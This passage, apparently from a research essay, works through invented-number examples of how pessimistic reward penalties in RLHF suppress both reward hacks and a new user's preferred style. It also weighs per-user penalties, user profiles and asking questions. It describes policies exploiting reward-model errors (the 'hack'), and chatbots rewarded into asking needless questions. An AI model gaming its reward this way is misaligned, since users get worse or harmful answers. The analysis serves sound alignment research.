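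The derivation by Hahami and colleagues requires the distribution of rewards to reflect real uncertainty, but makes no assumption about coverage. They report no experiments. Standard training records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same choice, which makes the predicted probabilities less reliable. With five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%, and it may be far too small if all the models share an error. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the hack would have an effective reward of 1.9 and still make up about 46% of answers.

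### What caution costs a new user

The same deduction applies to the style that the user actually wants. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the mean estimate for the preferred style is correct, at 1, and its standard deviation is $2/\sqrt k$ after $k$ answers from the user, the earlier approximation for a single feature. The reward for the average style is known to be 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Hahami and colleagues' formula then gives these results:

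| Answers from the user | Effective reward of preferred style | Share of responses in that style |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.50 | 0.006% |
| 10 | 0 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 83% |

After four answers, training has almost eliminated the user's preferred style, even though the best estimate is that the user likes it. After ten, the model uses that style 10% of the time, which is no more than the reference model did before training. A user who prefers the average style loses nothing, because the developer already knows how good that style is. Pessimism therefore harms users most when they are both new and unusual.

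Whether pessimism is worthwhile depends on how harmful the hack is. Suppose the average style is worth 0 to the user, the preferred style 1 and the hack −1. After ten answers, the pessimistic policy is worth 0.10, while a policy with a plain KL penalty ($\beta=0.29$) is worth 0.44, even though 19% of its answers contain the hack. If the hack is worth −5, perhaps because it leaves out a warning about a drug, the policy with the plain penalty is worth −0.31 and pessimism is clearly better. A developer might therefore accept more risk with tone than with medical facts.

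Pessimism also does not help when a user reliably approves of harmful answers, because more data only raise the lower bound on approval.

### Adjusting the penalty or asking the user

The works on pessimism discussed above did not test their methods on rewards learned for individual users, so the following adjustments remain untested there.

A developer could choose a separate $\beta$ for each user. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, a policy trained on fewer comparisons should stay closer to the reference model, so a new user would start with a large $\beta$ that falls as their answers accumulate. This would protect new users from mistakes about their tastes, but those with unusual tastes would get the average style for a long time, and people who never answer surveys would always get it.

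The strength of the pessimistic deduction can also be set separately from the KL penalty, since Hahami and colleagues tie the two together only for simplicity. If the developer keeps $\beta=0.2$ for the KL penalty but divides the variance by 2 instead of 0.4, the model gives the user with ten answers the preferred style 67% of the time, but the hack returns in 22% of its responses. The developer can't relax the deduction for the preferred style alone without being able to distinguish uncertainty about the style from uncertainty about the hack. One way to distinguish them might be to check whether the user's own answers reduce the uncertainty, as they may do for a style but not for a hack.

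Giving the reference model the user's profile may be more promising, because it may then use the preferred style more often. Suppose the preferred style rises from 10% to 60% of the reference model's answers, while the hack stays at 0.1%. With a strong penalty of $\beta=1$, the best policy then uses the preferred style in 80% of answers and the hack in only 0.4%. The benefit depends on the profile being right. It would also shrink if the reference model recited profiles, because the penalty would then keep the policy close to that behaviour. If 5% of the reference model's answers contained the hack and 60% the preferred style, the best policy at $\beta=1$ would use the hack 16% of the time.

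Asking the user questions reduces the uncertainty directly. In the table above, ten more answers raise the share of the preferred style from 10% to 58%, and well-chosen questions could achieve the same increase with fewer answers. Disagreement between policies could indicate when to ask. PEPO takes longer to produce a response when its policies disagree, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could then say it does not know. A personal assistant could instead offer two styles and let the user choose.

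Questions take up the user's time, and rewarding a model for asking them can lead to needless ones, as happened with some of the chatbots trained by Jaques and colleagues. If each question subtracts 0.1 points from the user's total, on the scale where an answer in the preferred style is worth 1, ten questions subtract 1 point and improve each later answer by about 0.48. The user is then better off from the third answer onwards. Someone with a single request would be better served by one question about that request, or by the average answer.
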